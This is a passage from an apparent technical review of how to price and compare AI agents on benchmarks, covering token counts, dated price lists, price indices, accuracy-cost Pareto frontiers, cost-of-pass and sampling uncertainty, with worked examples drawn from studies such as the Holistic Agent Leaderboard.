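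Token prices and token usage can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI describes two models that reached the same score eight months apart on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The earlier model produced 43 million output tokens and the later one 5 million, but the cost fell only about threefold. If output made up nearly all of the cost, the later model's output tokens were almost three times as expensive.

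### Publishing token counts and saving prices

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that evaluators publish input and output token counts alongside dollar costs, so that anyone can recalculate the costs later. They built a web page where readers can enter their provider's prices and see how the trade-off between accuracy and cost changes. Recalculating is free and avoids running the agent again. They estimated that one run of the SWE-agent scaffold on all of SWE-bench, which has over 2,000 tasks, could cost more than $8,000.

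The Holistic Agent Leaderboard follows this approach. For the results in their 2025 paper, Kapoor and colleagues applied token prices from 24 September 2025 to every model and made those prices easy to update. They also plot accuracy against token use and have released the logs of all 21,730 agent runs.

Researchers can also re-price results that other people produced. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs with archived copies of Artificial Analysis's price pages. Whenever a model's price changed, they calculated a new cost for the same run, which gave them 138 data points from 93 models on GPQA Diamond. They used the lowest price any host offered, so for open-weight models the accuracy and the price may have come from different hosts.

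The source of a price snapshot matters because a model can have several prices at once. When one model in Zhu's data came out, it had a discounted launch price from the developer, the developer's price as recorded by an aggregator, and resellers' prices. Zhu therefore follows one sales channel per provider and stores the URL and capture time of every price.

### One pair of agents at three sets of prices

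Suppose agents H and J each solve 60 of 100 tasks. An evaluator ran H on 1 February 2026 and J on 1 August, both without caching.

| | Agent H | Agent J |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per task | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Output tokens per task | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Prices on 1 February (input, output) | $5, $25 | Not yet on sale |
| Prices on 1 August | $2, $10 | $3, $15 |
| Prices on 15 November | $2, $10 | $1, $5 |

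The evaluator can report these results using prices from the day of each run, from a fixed base date (here 1 August), or from today (here 15 November).

| Prices used | H, cost per task | J, cost per task | Cheaper agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of each run | $3.00 | $1.50 | J |
| Base date | $1.20 | $1.50 | H |
| Today | $1.20 | $0.50 | J |

Prices on the day of the run show what the evaluation cost and what a buyer would have paid at the time. They are a poor basis for ranking H against J because H's figure predates a 60% price cut. An evaluator should still keep them, since only these figures can be checked against a bill.

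A fixed base date is best for following an agent's efficiency over time. If H's developer releases a version in December that uses 20% fewer tokens of every type, H's cost at August prices falls by 20%, regardless of later price changes. But the choice of base date can change how agents on different models rank, as with H, which beats J at August prices but loses to it at November prices.

Models released after the base date have no base price. The evaluator can use their launch prices, but then the table mixes prices from different dates. Alternatively, the evaluator can move the base date forward and re-price every entry, which can change the ranking of older results.

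A buyer choosing an agent needs today's prices. An agent's rank on a leaderboard that uses current prices can change without anyone running the agent again, so each published ranking needs a date. A leaderboard that stores token counts and dated prices can offer all three views, with today's prices as the default.

### Where re-pricing fails

Re-pricing assumes that the agent would have made the same calls at the new prices, but a dollar cap breaks that assumption. SWE-agent's developers stopped each run once it had cost $4, which Kapoor and colleagues estimated in 2024 would buy hundreds of thousands of tokens. At lower prices, the same $4 lets an agent work for longer.

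Suppose the bug-fixing agent has a $4 cap and needs 40 calls to finish. At Opus 5 prices, it can make 34 calls before it runs out of money, so it fails. At Opus 5.5 prices, it can make 48, so it succeeds at a cost of $3.07. An evaluator who re-priced the old log would report a failure costing $2.49, getting both the accuracy and the cost wrong.

Price rises are easier to handle, provided the log records the tokens used in every call. The evaluator can find where the run would have reached the cap at the new prices and count any later success as a failure. That doesn't work if the agent can see its remaining budget, as the bug-fixing agent can, because it might have worked differently if it had seen less money left.

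Evaluators can keep results comparable by capping calls or tokens instead of dollars. They can also set the cap very high and record how much the agent had spent when it solved each task. Anyone can later apply a lower cap, at any prices, as long as the agent didn't see its budget. METR (2026) similarly treats an agent's score as a function of its spending. It notes that evaluators often report the score at which this curve levels off, which is not well defined for an agent that keeps improving as it spends more.

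Routers, which send each request to one of several models, cause a similar problem if they take price into account. Suppose a router sends 70 of 100 tasks to a small model at $0.10 each and 30 to a large model at $1.00 each, for an average of $0.37. If the large model's price falls by 80%, re-pricing the log gives an average of $0.13. But at that price the router might send most of the tasks to the large model, which would raise both accuracy and cost. The size of these increases can't be estimated from the log, because the large model never attempted the other 70 tasks.

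Missing cache fields make the new cost uncertain even when the agent's behaviour would have stayed the same. The forty-call run used 5.1 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens. From those totals alone, an evaluator could say only that at Opus 5.5 prices the run costs between $1.82, if every input token was a cache read, and $21.20, if every one was fresh. The upper figure would be higher if some tokens were cache writes. In July 2024, before OpenAI introduced its caching discount, Kapoor and colleagues proposed publishing only input and output counts.

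The same weakness may affect the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues. Their token records include cached tokens, but they describe their archived price lists as containing only input and output prices. This should matter little for GPQA Diamond's short questions, but much more for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified.

A retired model has no current price. Evaluators sometimes have reason to apply its last price or its successor's, but nobody can buy an agent that runs on the retired model. Evaluators should therefore remove that agent from rankings meant for buyers and keep it in the historical record at its original price. They should do the same with a model's old results if the provider replaces its weights but keeps its name, because the old token counts and accuracy no longer describe what the provider sells.

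### How a price index works

Economists summarise many price changes with an index. How fast an AI price index falls depends mostly on how they handle new models. Suppose a market has two models, K and L, in January, and a third, M, arrives in February. Capability is on an invented scale, and prices are per million tokens.

| Model | Capability | January price | February price |
|---|---|---|---|
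| K | 2 | $10 | $9 |
| L | 1 | $2 | $2 |
| M | 2 | Not on sale | $3 |

A matched-model index compares each model's price only with that model's own earlier price. From January to February, K's price falls by 10% and L's stays the same. The geometric mean of the two price ratios is √(0.9 × 1.0) ≈ 0.95, so the index falls by about 5%. M has no January price, so it doesn't enter the index until March. The February index therefore doesn't reflect the saving for a buyer who needs a capability of 2 and can now pay $3 instead of $10.

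A quality-adjusted index tries to include that gain. The usual method, called a hedonic index, fits an equation to all the prices in both months:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect + error

The coefficient β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The change in the month effect is the price change at constant capability, and it equals

change in average log price − β × change in average capability

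In the example, the fitted β is 1.24. The average log price falls by 0.168 and the average capability rises by 0.167, so the log of the index changes by −0.168 − 1.24 × 0.167 = −0.374. Since e^(−0.374) = 0.69, the index falls by 31%. That is less than the 70% saving for a buyer who switches from K to M, because the index covers the whole market, most of which didn't become that much cheaper.

A price index per completed task multiplies each model's token price by the number of tokens the model needs. If model K charges $10 per million tokens and uses one million on a task, while model M charges $3 per million and uses two million, switching from K to M cuts the cost of the task from $10 to $6. That is a saving of 40%, although M's price per token is 70% lower. This is the most relevant kind of index for agents, but it requires token counts from each month as well as prices.

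### Prices per token and per task since 2025

Zhu calculated all three kinds of index for text and code models. The data contain 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. The capability scores, one per model, come from a total of 4,605 benchmark results. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logs). The quality-adjusted index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. In logs, that is about seven times as fast.

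The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs. The index's whole decline came from improvement in the models, which, valued at β, lowered the index by 0.58 a year. Half of the cumulative decline came in two months of 2025, when the data first include DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small GPT-5 models. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall.

The size of the decline is much less certain than its direction. Zhu uses ten benchmarks to link old and new models on the capability scale. Six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (correlation 0.998), but it lowered the annual decline from 0.51 to 0.34 because the index also uses the distances between models, which had changed. Across six combinations of benchmarks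 and statistical methods, the decline ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 a year, and two of the six intervals include zero.

A change of data source caused an error in the first version of the paper, which reported a fall of 0.73 a year up to August 2026. August was the only month with prices from live websites instead of archived pages, and nearly all the listings changed with the source. Models with a price in both July and August had a median change of zero. Zhu therefore ended the revised series in July. An evaluator who takes snapshots from one price site in spring and another in autumn can make the same mistake.

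Zhu's results per completed task are inconclusive:

| Method | Period | Annual change in logs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| Rolling 7-month regressions | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| Rolling 13-month regressions | March 2026 to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

Whether the estimate is positive or negative depends on the method and period, and every interval includes zero. Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months. The revised paper withdraws the first version's per-task result.

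### Why other studies find faster declines

Other researchers track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score instead of the whole market. METR defines this measure as the lowest spending at which an agent reaches a target score, so it has no finite value if the agent never reaches that score.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a benchmark at a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, based on models on the Pareto frontier. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Epoch AI's later report, *The Plunging Price of Thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), counts the tokens each model used and puts the fall at about 13-fold a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

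| Study | What it follows | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each model's own price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.4 to 2.4 across methods) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
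| Epoch AI, earlier analysis | Price per token for a fixed score | Three years | 9- to 900-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | From 2023 | 13-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's earlier one. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data start later, and they include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

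These estimates are higher than Zhu's, probably more because most of the studies behind them include 2023 or 2024 than because they follow the cheapest model. When Zhu followed the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability, that price still fell only 1.6- or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level.

The rate at which costs fall also depends heavily on the score chosen. In Gundlach's data, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a new level of performance falls by an average of 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Sustained for a full year, those rates would cut costs 75-fold and 5-fold. Costs may fall faster early on because the first company to reach a new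 level can charge extra until rivals catch up.

Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an extreme case from the same report. In early 2025, an o3-series model scored about 81% on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 per question, 725 times less. Buyers save this much only if they switch to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one appears, and according to the report, real users don't do this.

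Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models became larger and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of a run constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast.

### Using an index on an agent leaderboard

A leaderboard can't correct its costs by applying a price index to every entry. The index would scale the costs of agents that ran on the same day by the same factor, so their order would stay the same. Agents that ran on different days could change order, but that change would rest on the assumption that each model's price had followed the average.

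Agent H shows how large the error can be. It cost $3.00 per task in February and costs $1.20 at November prices.

| Method of updating H's February cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| H's own November prices | $1.20 |
| Zhu's matched-model rate | $2.84 |
| Zhu's quality-adjusted rate | $2.00 |
| A 5-fold annual fall, from Gundlach and colleagues | $0.84 |

The matched-model rate comes closest in principle, because it measures price changes on existing models, but it doesn't capture this model's unusually large cut. The other two rates include savings from new models, which H doesn't use, so they would make H look cheaper because of its competitors' progress.

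These indices also describe agents poorly. Zhu assumes three input tokens for every output token and ignores cache discounts, whereas the forty-call run has more than a hundred input tokens for every output token, most of them read from the cache. Gundlach and colleagues used only one software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and had data for only 19 models on it. Emberson and Roodman used mathematics, science and game puzzles.

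An index is more useful for judging claims about progress. Suppose a developer announces that its new agent costs 40% less per task than last year's and solves the same share of tasks. If quality-adjusted token prices also fell by 40% that year, the developer has only kept pace with the market and may not have made the agent more efficient. Comparing the two versions' token counts would show whether the agent's efficiency improved.

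Leaderboard maintainers who have dated prices and token counts can also build their own index by finding the cheapest agent that reached a given score at each date's prices. If H and J were the only agents in the example to solve 60% of the tasks, the lowest cost was $3.00 in February, $1.20 in August and $0.50 in November. H's price cut caused the first fall. J's price cut caused the second, since J would still have cost more than H at J's August prices.

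## Drawing the accuracy and cost frontier and testing it against other prices

With token counts and a dated price list, an evaluator can plot every agent's accuracy against its cost. The Pareto frontier shows which agents are worth considering at those prices. The evaluator can also use the token counts to calculate how far prices would have to move before a different agent belonged on the frontier.

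### From a scatter of agents to a frontier

Drawing the frontier takes three steps:

1. Plot every configuration as its own point. The same model with another scaffold or another reasoning effort is a separate point.
2. Remove every dominated agent, meaning one that some other agent beats on accuracy or cost without being worse on the other.
3. Decide whether to require a convex frontier, which also removes any agent that a random mix of two others would beat.

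The table applies these steps to results that Kapoor and colleagues collected for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. They ran twelve model settings in both SWE-agent, which is built for this kind of task, and a general-purpose scaffold. The table shows nine of the 24 results, each with the total cost of all 50 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Cost | Position |
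|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, SWE-agent | 0% | $4 | Pareto frontier only |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, SWE-agent | 24% | $5 | Convex frontier |
| DeepSeek V3, SWE-agent | 24% | $12 | Dominated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general scaffold | 26% | $117 | Pareto frontier only |
| GPT-5 (medium effort), SWE-agent | 46% | $163 | Convex frontier |
| o4-mini (high effort), SWE-agent | 50% | $248 | Pareto frontier only |
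| o4-mini (low effort), SWE-agent | 54% | $259 | Convex frontier |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high effort), SWE-agent | 54% | $389 | Dominated |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (high effort), SWE-agent | 54% | $1,600 | Dominated |

Six of the 24 agents are on the Pareto frontier. One is DeepSeek R1, which solved nothing but was the cheapest.

The argument for convexity is that a buyer can split tasks between two agents at random. If half the tasks go to GPT-5 and half to o4-mini at low effort, the buyer can expect to solve 50% of them for $211. o4-mini at high effort also solves 50% but costs $248, so the mix beats it. Sending a share w of the tasks to one agent and the rest to another gives

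accuracy = w × accuracy₁ + (1 − w) × accuracy₂
cost = w × cost₁ + (1 − w) × cost₂

so all the possible mixes lie on a straight line between the two agents.

Kapoor and colleagues required the frontier to be convex in their 2024 HumanEval study, which excluded a single call to GPT-4. Choosing at random between the escalation and warming agents would match its accuracy for $1.49 instead of $1.93. Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing*, uses the same random mixing to prove that each further gain in quality costs at least as much per point as the last. That result holds for the best possible strategy at each quality level, with mixtures allowed, so a chart of real agents can still be non-convex.

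The leaderboard also adds the point (0, 0) to every chart, because a buyer can always deploy no agent, spending nothing and solving no tasks. Adding this point removes DeepSeek R1 from the frontier and makes the agent with the highest accuracy per dollar the first corner of the convex frontier, since the slope of a line from (0, 0) to an agent is that agent's accuracy per dollar.

A buyer can use the remaining corners to work out the cost of each further solved task. Gemini solves 12 tasks at about $0.42 each. GPT-5 solves 11 more for an extra $158, or about $14 each, and o4-mini at low effort solves another 4 for an extra $96, or $24 each. Gemini is therefore the best choice for a buyer who values a solved task at less than $14, GPT-5 for one who values it at $14 to $24, and o4-mini at low effort for one who values it more. o4-mini at high effort is not the best choice at any value. This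 justifies requiring convexity better than random mixing does, because it applies even to buyers who would never split their tasks.

### When convexity and the zero point don't apply

Both arguments assume many tasks of similar value. A company with one bug to fix can't split it between two agents. Suppose the company has a budget of $5 and would pay each agent's average cost per task. GPT-5 costs $3.26, o4-mini at high effort $4.96 and o4-mini at low effort $5.18. The best affordable choice is o4-mini at high effort, which the convex frontier leaves out. Choosing randomly between the other two could keep the average cost within $5, but on this one task the company would either get GPT-5's lower chance of success or exceed its budget.

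This company has to fix the bug, and its alternative to using an agent is to pay an engineer. The engineer's cost and success rate therefore belong on the chart in place of the point (0, 0).

Convexity can also be the wrong requirement for a company with many tasks. A company that has promised customers at least 50% accuracy on every type of request can't average a good agent with a poor one. The straight line also assumes that tasks are assigned at random, so a company that can tell easy tasks from hard ones, or can check answers cheaply, may beat the line by trying a cheap agent first and switching to a more expensive one when the first fails.

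Evaluators who publish for many buyers can show the full Pareto frontier and mark the corners of the convex one.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

The results above come from a study that tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in 21,730 agent runs, at a cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. To make the results comparable, Kapoor and colleagues built a harness, a program that runs each task in its own isolated environment, records every model call and calculates costs. To test a scaffold, a developer only has to supply a function that takes a task and returns an answer. The team used hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut evaluation times from weeks to hours.

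At the prices of 24 September 2025, most frontiers rose steeply at low cost and then levelled off. Claude Opus 4.1 was the most expensive model, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, against $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. Without extra reasoning, it reached the frontier on only one of the eight benchmarks it ran on, CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers. It solved 51% of those tasks for $412 in a specialised scaffold. The team did not run it on Online Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

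On an average benchmark, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on seven of the nine frontiers, GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort were on four each, and DeepSeek R1 was on none. Gemini was often on the frontier because very few models cost less, so these counts don't rank the models by quality. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Gemini failed three quarters of the tasks.

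When the team plotted accuracy against tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of the eight benchmarks. So on at least two of those three, its price per token, rather than the number of tokens it used, kept it off the dollar frontier. A lower price could have put it there without any change to the agent.

The scaffold also made a large difference. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 solved 42% of tasks for $171 with the SeeAct scaffold, but 32% for $736 with Browser-Use. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better with Browser-Use (40% against 37%), but cost $1,577 instead of the $246 it cost with SeeAct.

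In 21 of 36 comparisons (58%), more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but that overstates the result because the 21 include ties. If reasoning had no effect, slightly more than half of the comparisons would be equal or lower by chance. The result is therefore good evidence against a large, consistent benefit, but weak evidence of harm. It also covers only modest amounts of reasoning for the Claude models, because "high" effort meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens.

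Three features of the study affect its frontiers:

- The team could afford only one run of most configurations, so they have no direct measure of how much a result would vary if repeated.
- SWE-agent used prompt caching, but the cost calculation charged full price for cached tokens. This makes SWE-agent look more expensive than it was, and by a different amount for each model.
- The counts of models on the frontier appear to average each model over its scaffolds. On the three benchmarks with results from two scaffolds, averaging both accuracy and cost in this way reproduces exactly the models that the paper lists as being on the frontier.

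Averaging across scaffolds changes which models are on the frontier. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Opus 4.1 at high effort averages 50% for $1,000 across its two scaffolds, the highest average accuracy, so it is on the frontier. o4-mini at low effort is not, because it did very badly in the general scaffold and averages only 30%. But a buyer can choose SWE-agent, where o4-mini matches Opus's accuracy for less than a sixth of the cost. Plotting every configuration separately avoids this problem.

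The version that appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same headline results as the October 2025 version, so the models it covers are now more than a year old. The team planned to add newer models and harder benchmarks over the following two years. Newer models could well produce similarly steep, sparse frontiers, but knowing which models were on the earlier ones is of little use to someone buying today.

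### How far a price has to move

Suppose agent P solves 60% of tasks at $0.40 each and agent Q solves 58% at $0.90, so P dominates Q. An evaluator can test how secure that result is by calculating how far Q's cost would have to fall to change it.

| Q's cost per task | Cut from $0.90 | Position of Q |
|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | None | P dominates it |
| Just under $0.40 | 56% | On the Pareto frontier, but not the convex one |
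| Just under $0.387 | 57% | On both, and ahead of P on accuracy per dollar |

To join the Pareto frontier, Q only has to cost less than the cheapest agent that is at least as accurate. To overtake P on accuracy per dollar, it has to cost less than

P's cost × (Q's accuracy ÷ P's accuracy) = $0.40 × 58/60 ≈ $0.387

In either case, the cut it needs is 1 − (break-even cost ÷ current cost).

With only these two agents on the chart, $0.387 is also Q's break-even cost for the convex frontier. A buyer could give P 96.7% of the tasks and leave the rest undone, which would solve 58% for $0.387 per task. Q must cost less than that to be on the frontier.

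The two thresholds separate once a third agent joins the chart. Suppose a cheap agent solves 30% at $0.05. A mix of that agent and P then solves 58% for

$0.05 + (58 − 30)/(60 − 30) × ($0.40 − $0.05) ≈ $0.377

so Q needs a 58% cut to join the convex frontier. It still overtakes P on accuracy per dollar at $0.387, though both are far behind the cheap agent on that measure.

The comparison between P and Q depends only on the ratio of their costs, so P also stops dominating Q if P's cost rises to more than 2.25 times its current level. If P's provider ends a half-price launch offer, P's cost rises to $0.80, and a cut of just over 11% in Q's cost is then enough to put Q on the Pareto frontier.

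The same calculation shows which leaderboard results were sensitive to price. The last column gives the price cut that would bring an agent's cost down to that of the cheapest agent that is at least as accurate.

| Agent | Cost | Cheapest rival at least as accurate | Rival's cost | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high effort), SWE-agent | $389 | o4-mini (low effort), SWE-agent | $259 | 33% |
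| o3, SWE-agent | $483 | GPT-5, SWE-agent | $163 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (high effort), SWE-agent | $1,600 | o4-mini (low effort), SWE-agent | $259 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Browser-Use | $1,577 | GPT-5, SeeAct | $171 | 89% |

Providers have cut some prices by 80% in a single step. If rivals' prices stayed the same, a cut that large would change the position of Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3, but not of Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.

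Accounting for cache discounts might make Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheaper than o4-mini without any price cut. Both models' costs exclude these discounts. If caching had lowered o4-mini's bill by 50% and Sonnet's by 70%, Sonnet would have cost $117 and o4-mini about $130. The paper doesn't give the cached token counts needed to check this.

### When input and output prices move separately

The break-even figures so far assume that all of a model's token prices change by the same proportion. Suppose that Q uses 150,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens per task, at $4 and $20 per million. Input then costs $0.60 and output $0.30. Q falls below P's cost when

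0.15 × input price + 0.015 × output price < $0.40

| Change in Q's token prices | Q's cost per task | Does P still dominate Q? |
|---|---|---|
| Both fall by 60% | $0.36 | No |
| Only input falls by 60% | $0.54 | Yes |
| Only input falls by 85% | $0.39 | No |
| Only output falls by 60% | $0.72 | Yes |
| Output becomes free | $0.60 | Yes |

Cutting only the output price could not put Q on the frontier, because Q's input alone costs more than P does in total. A 60% cut in output prices would matter much less for Q than the figure suggests. With caching, the inequality needs a separate term for each kind of input token.

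When two agents run on the same model, their order depends only on the ratio of the input price to the output price. Wang proves a theorem of this kind, called price-relativity, for the lowest cost of completing two different tasks. The same algebra works for two agents with fixed token counts. If agent 1 uses more input and agent 2 uses more output, they cost the same when

input price ÷ output price = (output₂ − output₁) ÷ (input₁ − input₂)

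Below this ratio, input is relatively cheap and agent 1 costs less. Above it, agent 2 does. (Wang's statement of the theorem has the two directions the wrong way round, but the proof has them right.)

The two GPT-5.6 Sol agents from the opening section differed by 100,000 output tokens and 600,000 input tokens, so the formula gives a break-even ratio of one sixth. Sol's old prices of $5 and $30 had that ratio, so the two agents cost the same. The August cut to $4 and $20 raised the ratio to one fifth, which made the agent with less input cheaper. If OpenAI had cut only the input price, the other agent would have become cheaper.

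If one agent uses more of both types of token, the formula gives a negative number, which no pair of prices can match.

Wang also proves a limit on how much a price change can alter the lowest cost of reaching a given quality. The limit is the largest input token count among the strategies involved times the change in the input price, plus the largest output token count times the change in the output price. For the two Sol agents, that is 1 million × $1 per million plus 150,000 × $10 per million, or $2.50. The lowest cost actually fell by $1.90, from $6.50 to $4.60. A small price change therefore has only a small effect on cost, but it can still reverse the ranking of two agents that are close. Readers can see when this has happened if a leaderboard shows costs next to ranks.

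### Reducing accuracy and cost to a single number

A ranking needs one number per agent, and the usual choice is accuracy per dollar or cost per solved task. Erol and colleagues call the expected cost of a correct answer the "cost-of-pass":

cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt succeeds

If an attempt costs $0.40 and succeeds 60% of the time, the cost-of-pass is $0.67. A buyer who retries until an attempt succeeds would spend this much on average, provided that attempts are independent and checking the answer costs nothing.

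The measure works well when tasks are interchangeable. A company that wants to find as many bugs as possible in a huge codebase for $1,000 doesn't care which bugs an agent misses, as long as there are always others to find.

Cost per solved task is a poor measure when particular tasks have to be done. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, it was $0.42 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $7.09 for GPT-5 and $9.59 for o4-mini at low effort. By this measure, Gemini is 23 times as good as o4-mini, although it failed 38 of the 50 tasks, and retrying might not help with those. An agent that spent a hundredth of a cent on each task and solved 1% of them would cost one cent per solved task and beat all three.

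The ratio counts what an agent spends on its failures but not what the failures cost the buyer. Suppose an engineer finishes every task that the agent fails, for $50 each, and can tell straight away which those are. The full cost per task is then

agent's cost + (1 − accuracy) × $50

| Agent | Cost per solved task | Full cost per task, with an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.42 | $38.10 |
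| GPT-5 | $7.09 | $30.26 |
| o4-mini (low effort) | $9.59 | $28.18 |

The order reverses. If the engineer cost $10 per task, Gemini would rank first on this measure too, so the choice of agent depends on the engineer's cost, which the benchmark can't supply. An evaluator can still use the slopes of the convex frontier to give the range of engineer costs over which each agent is the best choice.

A ratio can also give the same ranking after prices change without being useful. If o4-mini's prices fell by 80%, Gemini's 23-fold lead would shrink to about fivefold. Gemini would still be well ahead, but that doesn't make it a better choice for a company that needs its bugs fixed.

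Evaluators who publish a cost-of-pass should say how they average it. Suppose an agent makes one $1 attempt at each of two tasks, with a 100% chance of success on one and 10% on the other. Dividing the total cost by the expected number of successes gives $1.82. Averaging the two tasks' separate costs-of-pass, $1 and $10, gives $5.50, and that average becomes infinite if the agent has no chance of success on one of the tasks.

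### Uncertainty in accuracy and in cost

Both the accuracy and the cost of each point on the chart are estimates. If the tasks are a random sample, an accuracy of 54% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the 8-point gap between GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort could easily be due to chance.

Costs are uncertain too. Bai and colleagues typically found that the most expensive of four runs on a problem cost twice as much as the cheapest. If costs are roughly lognormal, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about a third of the average. With 50 equally expensive problems, run-to-run variation would produce an error of about 5% in the average cost. But the most expensive problem used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest on average, and the expensive problems also varied most between runs. If ten problems accounted for nearly all of the spending, the error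 would be closer to 11%.

Cost estimates from a small benchmark can also be wrong because of which tasks it contains. Bai and colleagues found that human estimates of difficulty were only weakly related to token use (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so choosing tasks to match those estimates helps only a little. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour.

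The models' relative costs seem steadier than the costs of individual runs. The models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the problems they all solved as on those they all failed. Kimi-K2 had the highest cost and the lowest accuracy of the eight, so better sampling would be unlikely to put it on the frontier.

Bai and colleagues sorted the four runs of each problem by cost and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents more often went back to view and edit the same files. An evaluator who happens to get expensive runs will therefore report a higher cost for the agent without a higher accuracy. A spending cap could still do harm, because it would also stop some runs that were about to succeed.

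Errors in accuracy and cost are also correlated. A sample with unusually many hard tasks lowers accuracy and raises cost, because agents tend to spend more on tasks they fail. If the relative standard errors were 13% for accuracy and 10% for cost, the relative error in cost per solved task would be about 16% with independent errors and 20% with a correlation of −0.5.

Bootstrapping is a simple way to handle all this. The evaluator draws a set of tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and uses that same set for every agent. Each task keeps its own result and cost, which preserves the link between failure and spending. If there are several runs per task, the evaluator also draws among the runs. Repeating this a few thousand times and redrawing the frontier each time shows how often each agent is on it.

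For agents P and Q, sampling error matters more than the price test. If each attempted 500 tasks and their results were independent, Q would be more accurate than P in about a quarter of the redrawn samples. P would not dominate Q in any of those samples, even with Q still at $0.90. The 56% break-even price cut therefore depends on a 2-point accuracy lead that could easily be due to chance.

A small correction to a score can also change whether one model dominates another. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues gave o4-mini 27% on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and GPT-5 30% at about five times the cost. Neither model dominated the other on those figures. The ICLR version gives both models 30%, so o4-mini dominates GPT-5.

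Evaluators should show sampling error separately from price changes. They can chart the agents at today's prices, with a shaded region around each one for sampling error, and redraw the chart for each alternative price list.

### A reporting checklist

A published frontier should come with the following:

- every configuration tested, including the dominated ones, with its model version, scaffold, reasoning effort and host;
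- the number of tasks and of runs per task, and whether any point is an average over several configurations;
- the token counts by type, the date of the price list, and how the cost calculation treats cached tokens;
- whether the frontier is convex, and whether it includes the point (0, 0);
- intervals for both accuracy and cost, and how often each agent is on the frontier when the evaluator resamples the tasks;
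- for each dominated agent that readers might consider buying, the price cut that would put it on the frontier, and whether that assumes input and output prices fall together;
- next to any single-number ranking, each agent's accuracy and the range of values per solved task for which it is the best choice.

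## Replacing dollars with tokens, computation, energy or time

A provider can change an agent's cost in dollars overnight, even if the agent does the same work. Evaluators can instead measure the work in tokens, arithmetic operations, electricity, chip time or minutes. These measures leave out the provider's markup, but they still depend on things other than the agent, such as model size and server load. For proprietary models, outsiders can usually get only token counts and elapsed time.

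### Tokens

Token counts are the easiest to obtain, because providers report them for billing. Discounts and price changes don't affect them. An evaluator comparing two scaffolds on one model often needs only token counts by type.

Token counts are hard to compare across models because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one, and tokenizers split the same text differently. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that token counts are not comparable across models or providers, and recommends reporting dollar costs together with the price list.

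Even on one model, a raw token total combines very different kinds of token. In Smékal's runs, output tokens were a small share of the total but accounted for half of the spending. *Proof of Time* includes cached tokens in its totals where it has them, so the total for an agent with a long history is mostly text that the model had already processed.

Some researchers therefore weight tokens by type. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) counts a cached input token as 1, a fresh input token as 2 and an output token as 12, based on its ratio of list prices for GPT-5.4. *Escher-Loop* (2026) counts an input token as a quarter of an output token, also based on API prices.

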